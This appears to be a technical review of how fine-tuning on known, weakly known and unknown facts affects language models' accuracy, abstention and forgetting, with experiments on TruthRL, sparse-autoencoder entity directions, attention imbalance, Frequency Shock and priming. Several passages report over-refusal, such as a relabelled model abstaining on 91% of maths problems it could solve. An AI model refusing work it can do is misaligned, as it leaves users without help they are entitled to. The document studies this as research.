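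Their remedy, CRaFT, starts with a short rehearsal run of this kind. If the model improves on a question during the run, CRaFT removes that question from the refusal examples. From the remaining questions, it picks the known ones that the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones that the model answers least consistently. They report less over-refusal and better overall performance. But because this selection favours unknown questions that the model answers inconsistently, it gives little training on questions where the model repeats the same wrong answer, and those errors may remain.

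### Rewarding the choice to abstain

RL avoids stale labels because the reward depends on the model's current answers, so nobody has to label questions as known or unknown in advance. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of replies and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a group of eight has one correct reply, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely. If five are correct, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is +0.5, so training makes abstention less likely.

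They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the CRAG question set and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The paper's main results come from models that could read retrieved documents. The table gives averages, as percentages of all questions, for models without documents, which had to rely on knowledge stored in their weights.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
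|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| SFT with relabelling | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| RL, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| RL, abstaining scored as 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

In the Llama columns, the model trained on relabelled data and the RL model trained with the three-valued reward abstained at nearly the same rate. The RL model's share of correct answers was 11 points higher and its share of wrong answers 13 points lower, so it was better at choosing when to abstain. For the relabelling, Wei and colleagues used the replacement form of R-Tuning and relabelled a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Scoring abstention as an error almost eliminated it, as the break-even formula predicts.

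As Wei and colleagues suggest, the second row seems to show that SFT on unknown facts causes guessing, though other effects of the training probably contribute. The same SFT reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%, so it damaged more than factual recall. Much of that drop could have occurred because the model learned to answer without reasoning first.

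GSM8K also provides the clearest example of over-refusal. The relabelled model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Refusal learned from trivia can therefore spread to tasks the model can do well, and the training method strongly affects whether this happens.

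How much to reward abstention depends on what errors cost. Wei and colleagues varied this reward for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their score also counts an abstention as 0, since it is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2, so the best training reward depends on how users would score an abstention.

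Adding knowledge labels to the three-valued reward did not help. When the researchers gave +1 for abstaining on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, the average score with documents fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the model's knowledge changing during training, the same problem Zhu and colleagues found with relabelling. The method still needs questions whose answers a program or another model can check, and the main experiments cover only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

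### What separates familiar from unfamiliar

All these methods rely on something inside the model that differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

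The researchers read the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few components from a large dictionary. Each component corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and often to a recognisable property of the text. For each component, they subtracted the share of unknown subjects that activated it from the share of known subjects that did. The components that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the components for unknown subjects were active more often and those for known subjects less often.

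The researchers then changed the activations of the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Amplifying the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every question about unknown subjects and even a question about a famous player. The unaltered model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but amplifying the "known" direction made it invent an answer. Random directions served as a control. The added signal was about twice as large as the activation itself, so these tests show that the direction can trigger a refusal, not that it normally does. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals, which is better evidence for its normal role. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

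The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism from pretraining. This fits the TriviaQA experiment, where training on matched refusals would let the model connect "I don't know" to an existing signal, to which random refusals have no consistent relationship.

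The "unknown" direction also weakens the attention that normally carries a subject's attributes to the position where the model writes its answer. Dang and colleagues saw reduced attention to people's names after fine-tuning on unknown people. The two effects may be related, but neither study tested whether training on unfamiliar facts makes the model treat known subjects as unknown.

A signal that a subject is familiar cannot prevent every unfounded answer, because a model can recognise a subject and still lack the fact in question. Qwen 3 4B could describe the Brandenburg Gate but was wrong about its material. Ferrando and colleagues found other components that seem related to uncertainty and predict wrong answers, and these may be more useful in such cases. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

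## Harm from facts the model has stored weakly

A model sees many facts only a few times in pretraining and stores them weakly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning on these facts can lower accuracy on other questions, although Schulman's argument implies that it is safe because the model has something to base its answer on. The paper's explanation also suggests why a model that learns to answer everything might stop naming Ernest Holmes, even if it still stores his name.

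### A simulation in which the model has seen every fact

Ghosal and colleagues first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on an artificial language. Each fact consisted of three tokens, one each for a subject, a relation and an answer, like "USA, capital, Washington". During pretraining they drew the relations with equal probability but the subjects from a Zipf distribution, in which the subject ranked *k* appears with probability proportional to 1/*k*^α. If α is 1, the hundredth subject appears a hundredth as often as the first. This imitates real text, where a few subjects appear often and most are rare.

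For fine-tuning, the researchers replaced each relation token with a new token that stood for a question about that relation, so the model had to learn to retrieve old facts in a new format. Accuracy on held-out questions was about 10 points higher after fine-tuning on the most popular subjects than after fine-tuning on the least popular ones.

All the training answers were true, and all the facts had appeared in the pretraining data. The gap was present even when the model could complete every fact in its original format. A higher α widened the gap and more pretraining narrowed it, which suggests that the model had stored the rare facts, but less firmly.

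This is a problem for any simple division of facts into known and unknown. A developer who tested this model in the pretraining format would label every fact as known, keep all the demonstrations and still get the worse result if most of them were about rare subjects. Similarly, in the PaLM 2-S experiments, long training on WeaklyKnown facts caused the model to get many HighlyKnown questions wrong.

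### How attention can hide a stored fact

To explain the result, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer. A question has two tokens, the subject *s* and the question type *p*. Each token gives every possible answer a score, and the network adds the scores after weighting them by attention:

$$\text{score}(a) = A_s\, v_s(a) + A_p\, v_p(a), \qquad A_s + A_p = 1$$

Here *v*ₛ(*a*) is the score for answer *a* from the subject, *v*ₚ(*a*) is the score from the question type, and *A*ₛ and *A*ₚ are the attention weights. The model outputs the answer with the highest total.

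Fact salience is the score that the subject gives to the correct answer:

$$S(s, r, a) = v_s(a) = \phi(a)^{\top} W_V\, \phi(s)$$

where *φ* turns a token into a vector and *W*_V is a matrix of learned weights. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the minimum salience of a fact rises with the number of times it appears in pretraining. This is their reason for using popularity as a stand-in for salience in large models, where they cannot compute it.

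A separate matrix sets the attention weights, so a change in attention can hide a fact without erasing it. Let *d* be the difference between the highest score that the question type gives to any answer and the score it gives to the correct one. If no score is negative, the correct answer cannot come out ahead when

$$A_s\, S \;\le\; A_p\, d$$

A fact with low salience can meet this condition even when the subject still has a fair share of the attention, whereas a fact with high salience meets it only when the subject has very little.

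Suppose that in the question about Scott McGrew's work, the question type alone gives a score of 3 to "actor" and 1 each to "journalist" and "politician", so *d* is 2 for both "journalist" and "politician". Suppose also that McGrew's name gives 4 to "journalist", Barack Obama's name gives 10 to "politician", and all other scores are 0.

| Attention on the name | McGrew: "journalist" | McGrew: "actor" | Obama: "politician" | Obama: "actor" |
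|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

With equal attention, the model gets both answers right. At 30%, it outputs "actor" for McGrew, and at 10% it outputs "actor" for both men, although the scores from their names have not changed.

Fine-tuning can cause this shift because it moves attention towards the token that better supports the training answer. If *f*(*b*) is the probability that the model currently gives to answer *b*, the relevance of the subject is

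$$s_{\text{rel}} = v_s(a) - \sum_b f(b)\, v_s(b)$$

and the relevance of the question type, *p*_rel, has the same form with *v*ₚ. When *s*_rel is smaller than *p*_rel, a training step reduces attention on the subject. It does so for every subject in questions of that type, because they all share the question token whose weight has risen.

Edwin Wallock, for instance, was an obscure actor. His name does little to raise the score of "actor", while the question type already favours it, so training on him moves attention away from names. Vanessa Angel is much better known, and training on her moves attention towards names. The direction also depends on the answer. With the scores above, training on an obscure journalist would move attention towards names, because the question type favours the wrong occupation. The model should therefore be most likely to learn the shortcut when one answer dominates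 a type of question.

When Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned a one-layer network, attention began to shift only after the network had learned all the facts. Attention to the subject then fell towards zero and accuracy dropped steeply, which resembles the late decline in PaLM 2-S. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports a related stage in simple networks trained from scratch. These networks first gave all answers about equal probability, then answered from the relation alone, and only later learned which answer belonged to which subject. Answering from the relation alone is apparently easier to learn than the facts.

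### Tests on Llama 2 and Mistral

A one-layer network is very different from a language model, so the researchers also tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Their most careful experiment used PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. They kept only the questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor" respectively, then split them in half by the popularity of the subject. Vanessa Angel, whose page had a popularity count of 157,667, was in the more popular half, while Edwin Wallock, with a count of 68, was in the less popular half.

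Both training sets contained the same three answers, none of which was correct for any test question, so a model that relied on them would answer incorrectly. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the better-known half and 37.4% after training on the lesser-known half. Prompting without fine-tuning scored 20.1%, so even the worse training set helped overall.

On the most popular fifth of the test questions, the two fine-tuned models did about equally well. The model trained on the better-known half gained an advantage as the researchers included less popular questions. Similarity between the training and test sets doesn't explain this, because the advantage would then have been largest on popular questions. In Llama, attention on the subject's name was also lower after training on the lesser-known half, in all but the first few layers. This matches the theory, though the researchers did not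 test whether restoring the attention would bring back the correct answers.

They then compared training on the better-known half of ordinary question sets with training on the lesser-known half. The better-known half led to scores about 7 points higher on history questions from MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. For MMLU, they ranked questions by the base model's loss instead of page views. Training on the best-known 30% of the MMLU questions beat training on all of them by up to 2.5 points, so the remaining MMLU questions did harm. On the other two sets, the better-known half only matched or slightly beat the full set, so the lesser-known facts may have been useless rather than harmful.

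The researchers chose the learning rate, stopping point and other settings separately for each training set, and the gap remained even with early stopping. Training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the better-known half. According to the theory, this is because the random half includes some well-known facts, which push the model's attention back towards names.

These tests can't establish that the models had stored the lesser-known facts at all, which is guaranteed only in the simulation. In 10 of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues examined, the gap between popular and rare facts was larger in recall than in storage. The three exceptions were Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are of similar size, so they may not have stored some of the lesser-known facts.

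### Frequency Shock

A year earlier, in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) found another way fine-tuning can override correct answers. They asked T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, to fill in the blank in "Marat Makhmutov was born in ___", and it correctly answered Moscow. After fine-tuning on data in which Moscow and Baku were each the answer to five birthplace questions, it answered Baku.

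Baku and Moscow may each appear five times in the fine-tuning data, even though Baku is much rarer than Moscow in ordinary text. Kazemi and colleagues argue that the model responds to the difference between the frequencies in the fine-tuning data and those it learned in pretraining. It then predicts unexpectedly frequent answers too often and unexpectedly infrequent ones too rarely, an effect they call Frequency Shock.

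To measure it, they fine-tuned T5 on data in which all the answers to a given type of question were equally common. They then counted how often the model named ten well-known cities, such as London and Paris, and ten rarer places, such as Tirana and Boise. It named the rarer places six times as often as before, and its accuracy when it did so fell from 47.9% to 14.4%. It named the well-known cities almost a third less often, but its accuracy when it did rose from 41.2% to 68.5%, presumably because it now named London only when the evidence for it was strong.

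The effect of fine-tuning depended on how well the training answers matched the test answers. When their frequencies were similar, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 35.2% to 51.9%. When the two sets had no answers in common, it lowered accuracy from 19.5% to 18.0%. In the second case, the researchers checked 60 questions on which T5 had switched from the right birthplace to a wrong one, and 59 of the wrong answers were in the training set. Averaging the fine-tuned model's scores with those of the original model, prompted with examples, reduced this bias toward training answers. Mixing the original pretraining task into fine-tuning also reduced it.

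Frequency Shock concerns rare answers, whereas Ghosal and colleagues studied rare subjects. In terms of the one-layer network, Frequency Shock changes the scores that the question type gives to each answer, and attention imbalance changes how much those scores count. The two could reinforce each other, since a bias towards Baku does more harm when the model gives little attention to the name Makhmutov. But Frequency Shock can't explain the gap in the controlled PopQA experiment, where both halves had the same answers. It may explain part of the gap on the full question sets, where the answers were not matched.

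### Why moderately known facts may train best

PaLM 2-S did better after training on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones, so better-known facts do not always make better training examples.

Much of this conflict comes from the size of the groups. HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts together make up about 47% of EntityQuestions for PaLM 2-S. If popularity followed the categories exactly, the better-known half would consist roughly of these two groups, and the lesser-known half of WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts. Comparing the halves therefore gives little evidence about which facts within the better-known half are most useful.

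Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They sorted EntityQuestions facts about locations into five levels by how often the base model completed them correctly under varied templates, then trained on 1,920 facts from one level at a time. The table shows test accuracy in percent for LLaMA-3-8B. The middle column is the researchers' own measure, which weights all five levels of test question equally. The last column weights each level by its number of questions.

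| How often the base model was right on the training facts | Equal weights | Weighted by questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5 | 31.4 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 | 42.2 |
| 25–50% | 57.5 | 44.4 |
| 50–75% | 55.2 | 40.3 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 | 38.7 |

Fine-tuning on the best-known facts gave much better results than fine-tuning on unknown ones, but fine-tuning on facts that the model got right a quarter to half of the time gave better results than either. LLaMA-3-70B showed the same pattern under equal weights.

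The theory of attention imbalance allows for such a peak. The push towards names is *s*_rel − *p*_rel, which shrinks as the model approaches certainty. With the occupation scores used above and equal attention, the push is −0.31 for an actor whose name gives "actor" a score of 1, so attention moves away from names. The push rises to +0.18 at a score of 4, but is only +0.04 at a score of 10, because the model already gives the right answer a probability above 99% and has little left to learn. Ghosal and colleagues did not test this prediction. A direct test would need to measure attention after training on narrow bands of salience.

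*From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) found a similar peak in a different task, matching biomedical terms to database identifiers. Fine-tuning worked best for terms of medium frequency and gave negligible gains on a vocabulary made up mostly of rare terms. The study measured whether models learned the terms, so it does not show whether training on rare terms damaged other knowledge.

Ye and colleagues also found that accuracy peaked at only 240 training examples, whatever the level of the training facts. For facts that LLaMA-3-8B never got right, training on 1,920 examples gave a score 8.9% lower than training on 240, even though training lasted a single epoch. The gap between training on these facts and training on the 25–50% group was about 8 points with 240 examples and 12 with 1,920.

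### Evidence from newer models

Later work by Dang and colleagues partly supports the attention theory. When they ended training with a small batch of known facts, both accuracy and attention on the names in the questions rose.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the evidence less clear-cut. The researchers tested three Qwen models released in 2026 and Gemma 4 31B by teaching each model a false fact, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and checking which of its previously correct answers changed. In all four models, popular answers were more likely to become wrong than rare ones.

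This seems to reverse the finding that weakly stored facts are the fragile ones, but the two studies define popularity differently. Zhang and colleagues count how many facts in their database share the same answer, while Ghosal and colleagues count views of the subject's page. A question from the PopQA experiment, "In what country is Robinson?", has an obscure subject and a very common answer, "USA". It belongs to the least popular half by page views but would probably rank among the most popular facts by shared answers. A model may also get such questions right by guessing the usual answer for that type of question, and such a guess could change easily.

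The training also differed in using false updates, which contradict what the model has stored and so may cause more interference than true but obscure facts would. In one set of runs on Qwen3.5-9B, an average of 80% of the previously correct answers became wrong, far more than in any of the experiments with true facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare facts may be lost because preserving them does little to reduce the training loss, while popular facts may be lost because they conflict directly with the new fact.

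## How learning new facts disturbs old ones

A single new text can change what a model writes about things the text never mentions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of PaLM 2 on a short invented passage about hurricanes that ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and it used the same word for sand and human skin. The researchers call this effect priming, a term from psychology for when exposure to one event influences the response to a related one.

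### How a new word spreads

To find out which texts cause priming, Sun and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a dataset of 1,320 short passages, which they named Outlandish. Each passage contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword has 110 passages, which range from true statements to dull stories, deliberate falsehoods and, at the far end, words in random order.

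The researchers inserted one passage at a time into ordinary training, either instruction fine-tuning or further pretraining on Wikipedia. In each batch of eight examples they replaced one with the passage, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model phrases on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and measured the probability of the keyword as the next word. The priming score is

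$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{mean over test phrases } T \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}$$

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 for sand and from 0.0001 to 0.002 for water. The ratios are 100 and 20, so the score is 60, although the model would still almost never write the word. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the output has changed. The researchers also sampled text from the model and found that the keyword appeared more often as the score rose. In some cases it displaced an answer the model had been fairly sure of, such as grey for sand.

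They compared eight properties of the passages measurable before training, including length, readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while more expected ones caused very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and also among passages that shared a keyword. All 110 passages for "vermilion", for example, have the same test phrases and starting probabilities, so the rarity of the word itself cannot explain why some passages prime more than others.

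Many of the answers that SliCK labels Unknown probably fall in this surprising range. But SliCK draws too few samples to measure a probability of one in a thousand, and most of the Outlandish passages are far stranger than "Benedict is in Hubbard County". When the researchers ran the same test on 100 short statements from CounterFact, an existing set of false facts for research on editing models, the amount of priming varied less than it did with Outlandish.

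Even when the model saw the passage only once in every 20 batches, three presentations were enough for the relationship between surprise and priming to appear. A passage about a colour had much less effect on phrases about countries or jobs than on phrases about colours. When the researchers inserted two passages on different themes together, each caused as much priming as it did alone. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when they put a passage in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

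The link may exist because a surprising keyword takes more learning. Raising its probability to nearly 1 requires a larger change to the model when it starts at 0.00001 than when it starts at 0.1, and a larger change might affect other contexts more. In PaLM 2, priming rose fastest for the passages whose keywords became probable fastest in their own context during the first five training steps. This pattern did not hold in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say that they don't know the mechanism. However, priming fell when they reworded passages to lead up to the keyword more gradually, which is evidence that surprise causes priming and is not just correlated with it.

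### Known answers that disappear

Outlandish measures how far the effects of one new text spread, but a fine-tuning set may contain thousands of new facts about similar subjects. *How do language models learn facts?* examined this case with models trained on synthetic biographies, which contain sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". Because the biographies were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly which facts each model had seen. Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the models' knowledge of the original ones. Replay, which mixes some of the original biographies back into the training data, helped only partly.

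The model's attention patterns stayed largely stable while it lost these facts. The researchers therefore suspect that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to hold many of a transformer's factual associations. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Dang and colleagues, who measured weaker attention on people's names after similar training and obtained a partial recovery by holding the attention layers' output steady. Both kinds of damage may occur, in proportions that depend on the model and its data.

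Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cause of the 15-point loss described earlier, which they saw in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model pretrained on real text. They trained it on facts about the countries of places, the capitals of countries, and the languages and countries of origin of artistic works. Half of these facts were HighlyKnown and half were Unknown. They then tested the model on held-out HighlyKnown facts about the same relations. Its final accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 95.8% when they trained it without the Unknown facts. In the two larger models, the gap was 11 to 12 points.

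Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown questions dropped from about 64% to 43%. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at about 60%.

Training on known facts can also do harm. When the training set contained only HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 15–17% to 4–5%, but it stayed at about 14% when the set also included Unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts makes the model worse at retrieving difficult ones. A developer who removed every unfamiliar example based only on the HighlyKnown scores would miss this decline.

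The comparison shows that the Unknown facts cause most of the loss of HighlyKnown answers, but not why. The training loss on a known example soon falls close to zero, after which the example barely changes the weights, whereas an unknown fact keeps changing them until the model has memorised it. The harm might come from how much the weights change, from the model learning to answer without knowledge, or from some relation between the new facts and the old ones.

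### Invented towns and random identifiers

To separate these possibilities, Kaplan and colleagues used one question, "Which country is X located in?", and varied only X. In one condition, X was a made-up name built by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, X was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They paired each X with a real country chosen at random, keeping the countries about equally common, and trained models on 1,000 to a million of these pairs.

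The models learned every pair in both conditions and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. On held-out real places, however, accuracy fell 39 points from its peak with a million invented names, compared with 0 to 4 points at every scale with identifiers.

Changing the answers in the training pairs had little effect on the loss. The researchers repeated the test with a million pairs, replacing the real countries first with invented country names and then with identifier-like labels. When the pairs used town-like names, the loss was 38 points with real countries, 38 with invented ones and 41 with labels. When identifiers replaced the town-like names, the loss was about 4 points with all three kinds of answer.

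Town-like names and identifiers differ in many ways, so the researchers also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with random ones. They measured how closely the untrained model's internal representations of these names resembled those of real cities. Their main measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also trained a linear probe to estimate whether a name belongs to a city. The table shows the results for 10,000 pairs.

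| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Loss on known places (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity existed before fine-tuning, so training on the pairs did not create it. The order of the cosine values was the same in two smaller repeat runs, but the probe reproduced that order in only one of them. Four conditions are enough to establish an order but not the shape of the relationship, and replacing tokens also makes a name less like a word, which might have other effects. Kaplan and colleagues tested only one relation to keep the question, the range of answers and the task constant, so the experiment does not show whether new facts about towns would harm what the model knows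 about books.

### Why Bergadena can move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model in which all facts share one matrix. Each place *x* has a vector *k*ₓ, called its key, and each country *y* has a vector *u*_y. The memory stores every fact by adding the product of the two:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{\text{country}(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

To answer a question about a place, it multiplies the matrix by the place's key and compares the result with each country's vector. The score of country *y* is

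$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x = \sum_{x'} \left(u_y \cdot u_{\text{country}(x')}\right)\left(k_{x'} \cdot k_x\right)$$

If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, only Milan's entry contributes to the answer to a question about Milan, so Italy scores 1 and every other country scores 0. Real keys are not at right angles, so a question about Milan also retrieves a little of what the memory stores about similar names. This does no harm when the similar name is Bergamo, which is also in Italy.

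Fine-tuning on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the same matrix. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of Greece after a softmax has turned the scores into probabilities. Its derivative with respect to a country's score is that country's probability, minus 1 in the case of Greece. A gradient step with learning rate *η* therefore changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta \left(u_{\text{Greece}} - \sum_y p_y\, u_y\right) k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

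where *p*_y is the probability that the model gave to country *y* for Bergadena before the step. Multiplying this change by Milan's key gives the effect on Milan:

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta \; u_y \cdot \left(u_{\text{Greece}} - \sum_{y'} p_{y'}\, u_{y'}\right) \times \left(k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\right)$$

The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much the other factors affect the prediction for Milan. Those factors depend on the countries and on what the model had predicted about Bergadena.

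Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that the country vectors are at right angles, that *η* is 0.5, and that the model initially gives Bergadena a 60% probability of being in Italy, 30% in Spain and 10% in Greece. The step then pushes Greece up by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Italy down by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, each multiplied by the overlap. Suppose also that the overlap with Milan is 0.7 for Bergadena and 0.05 for an identifier, and that the model starts with the same probabilities for the identifier as for Bergadena.

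| Score for Milan | Before | After learning about Bergadena | After learning about the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.99 |
| Greece | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.02 |

Italy's lead shrinks from 1.00 to about 0.48 in the middle column and to about 0.96 in the last. A second town-like name with the same numbers would make Greece the model's answer for Milan, while it would take 27 identifiers to have the same effect.

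In the experiment, countries are assigned at random, so some of the pushes cancel out. Another name resembling Milan might have Italy as its country and restore part of the lead. Kaplan and colleagues split the total effect into an average push, which stays bounded and fades as the model learns the new facts, and a random part, which grows with the number of facts. From the random part they derive

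$$\Pr[\text{forget } x] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

Here *m* is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, *d* is the number of dimensions, *ρ*ⱼ is the overlap between *x* and the *j*-th new key, and *g* is a decreasing function. The overlaps are squared because the variances of random pushes add, as in a random walk. If the overlap is constant, 100 times as many facts make the random part ten times as large.

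The formula implies that facts with a small lead are the easiest to lose. The MaybeKnown results suggest this is true, but almost any account of forgetting would imply it too. The formula also explains why the names matter so much more than the answers, since the answers don't affect the overlap.

The theory predicts the damage less well when both the number of facts and the type of name change. If the cosine values in the table are the overlaps, a million identifiers give an *S* of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand town-like names cannot give more than 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. The cosine values probably overstate the overlap that matters. Vectors inside a language model often share a large component, which makes even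 unrelated names look similar. Pushes through that component would affect every place alike and largely cancel when the countries are balanced. The overlap might also be smaller in the layers that store the facts. Either explanation could reconcile the theory with these results, but the measured similarities support it only when the number of facts is fixed.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and list several idealisations. For example, the derivation assumes that no new fact shares an answer with another new fact or with a held-out one. Both assumptions are false when the answers are countries. The derivation also treats the keys as fixed during training.

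The keys did move. The researchers compared the model's representations of held-out places before and after training, using one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. In every condition, the distance rose to about 5% during the first epoch, while the model was learning the format. It then stayed there when the invented places were named with identifiers, but rose to about 11% when they had town-like names. So learning about invented towns disturbed the representations of real ones, which fits the idea of interference, although the simplified mathematics leaves this movement out. The representations of real and invented places also moved apart, possibly because the model was learning to distinguish them.

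The same memory would produce some priming. The vermilion passage shares words with a phrase about the colour of sand, so their keys should overlap, and phrases about jobs should overlap less. But the memory doesn't explain the threshold at one in a thousand. A gradient step pushes the new answer's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, which is 0.9 for a keyword with a probability of 0.1 and almost 1 for a keyword with a probability of 0.00001. The surprising keyword needs more steps to learn, so it should cause more priming by the end of training, but priming should increase gradually as the keyword's probability falls. Priming should also correlate with memorisation, which it did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma.

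### Guessing, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues use the experiment with invented names to compare three explanations of lost answers. They acknowledge that more than one could be true.

If new facts pushed out old ones because the model ran out of space, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. A million identifiers did almost no damage, so a shortage of space cannot explain the 39 points lost with a million names. But the test required little capacity. Choosing one of 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million choices take under eight million bits, and the model has about 1.5 billion weights. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model close to its limit would behave.

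Kaplan and colleagues argue that if learned guessing were the cause, identifiers should do as much damage as names, because the model has no basis for either answer and learns both completely. Interference predicts the difference they found, as well as the graded results in between.

Gekhman and colleagues favoured learned guessing because the harm in PaLM 2 extended to relations missing from the training data. Interference might also produce this pattern, since the names of people, books and organisations in one relation can resemble those in another. The resemblance is usually weaker than between names in the same relation, which is consistent with the smaller harm to the missing relations. This explanation remains a conjecture because nobody has yet repeated the identifier test across relations.

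The experiment also helps interpret the finding by Dang and colleagues that damage spreads mainly between similarly worded questions. "Which country is Loc_fcfb46ee located in?" is worded exactly like a question about Milan except for the name, yet training on such questions did almost no damage. Similar wording is therefore not enough to cause harm when the subjects are very different. Dang and colleagues trained on questions about invented people with ordinary-looking names, so similar names could have contributed to the damage they measured.

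The identifiers are weaker evidence against learned guessing than they appear, because a model can learn to guess only on certain inputs. The strings beginning with "Loc_" are easy to recognise, and a model could learn to assign arbitrary countries to them while still answering questions about real cities from memory. Guessing learned on a name like Bergadena would be more likely to spread to real cities like Milan, because the names are harder to tell apart. The fallback responses that Kang and colleagues studied also depend on the input in this way. The graded series doesn't rule out learned guessing either, because guessing should also spread further as the new names become more like real ones.

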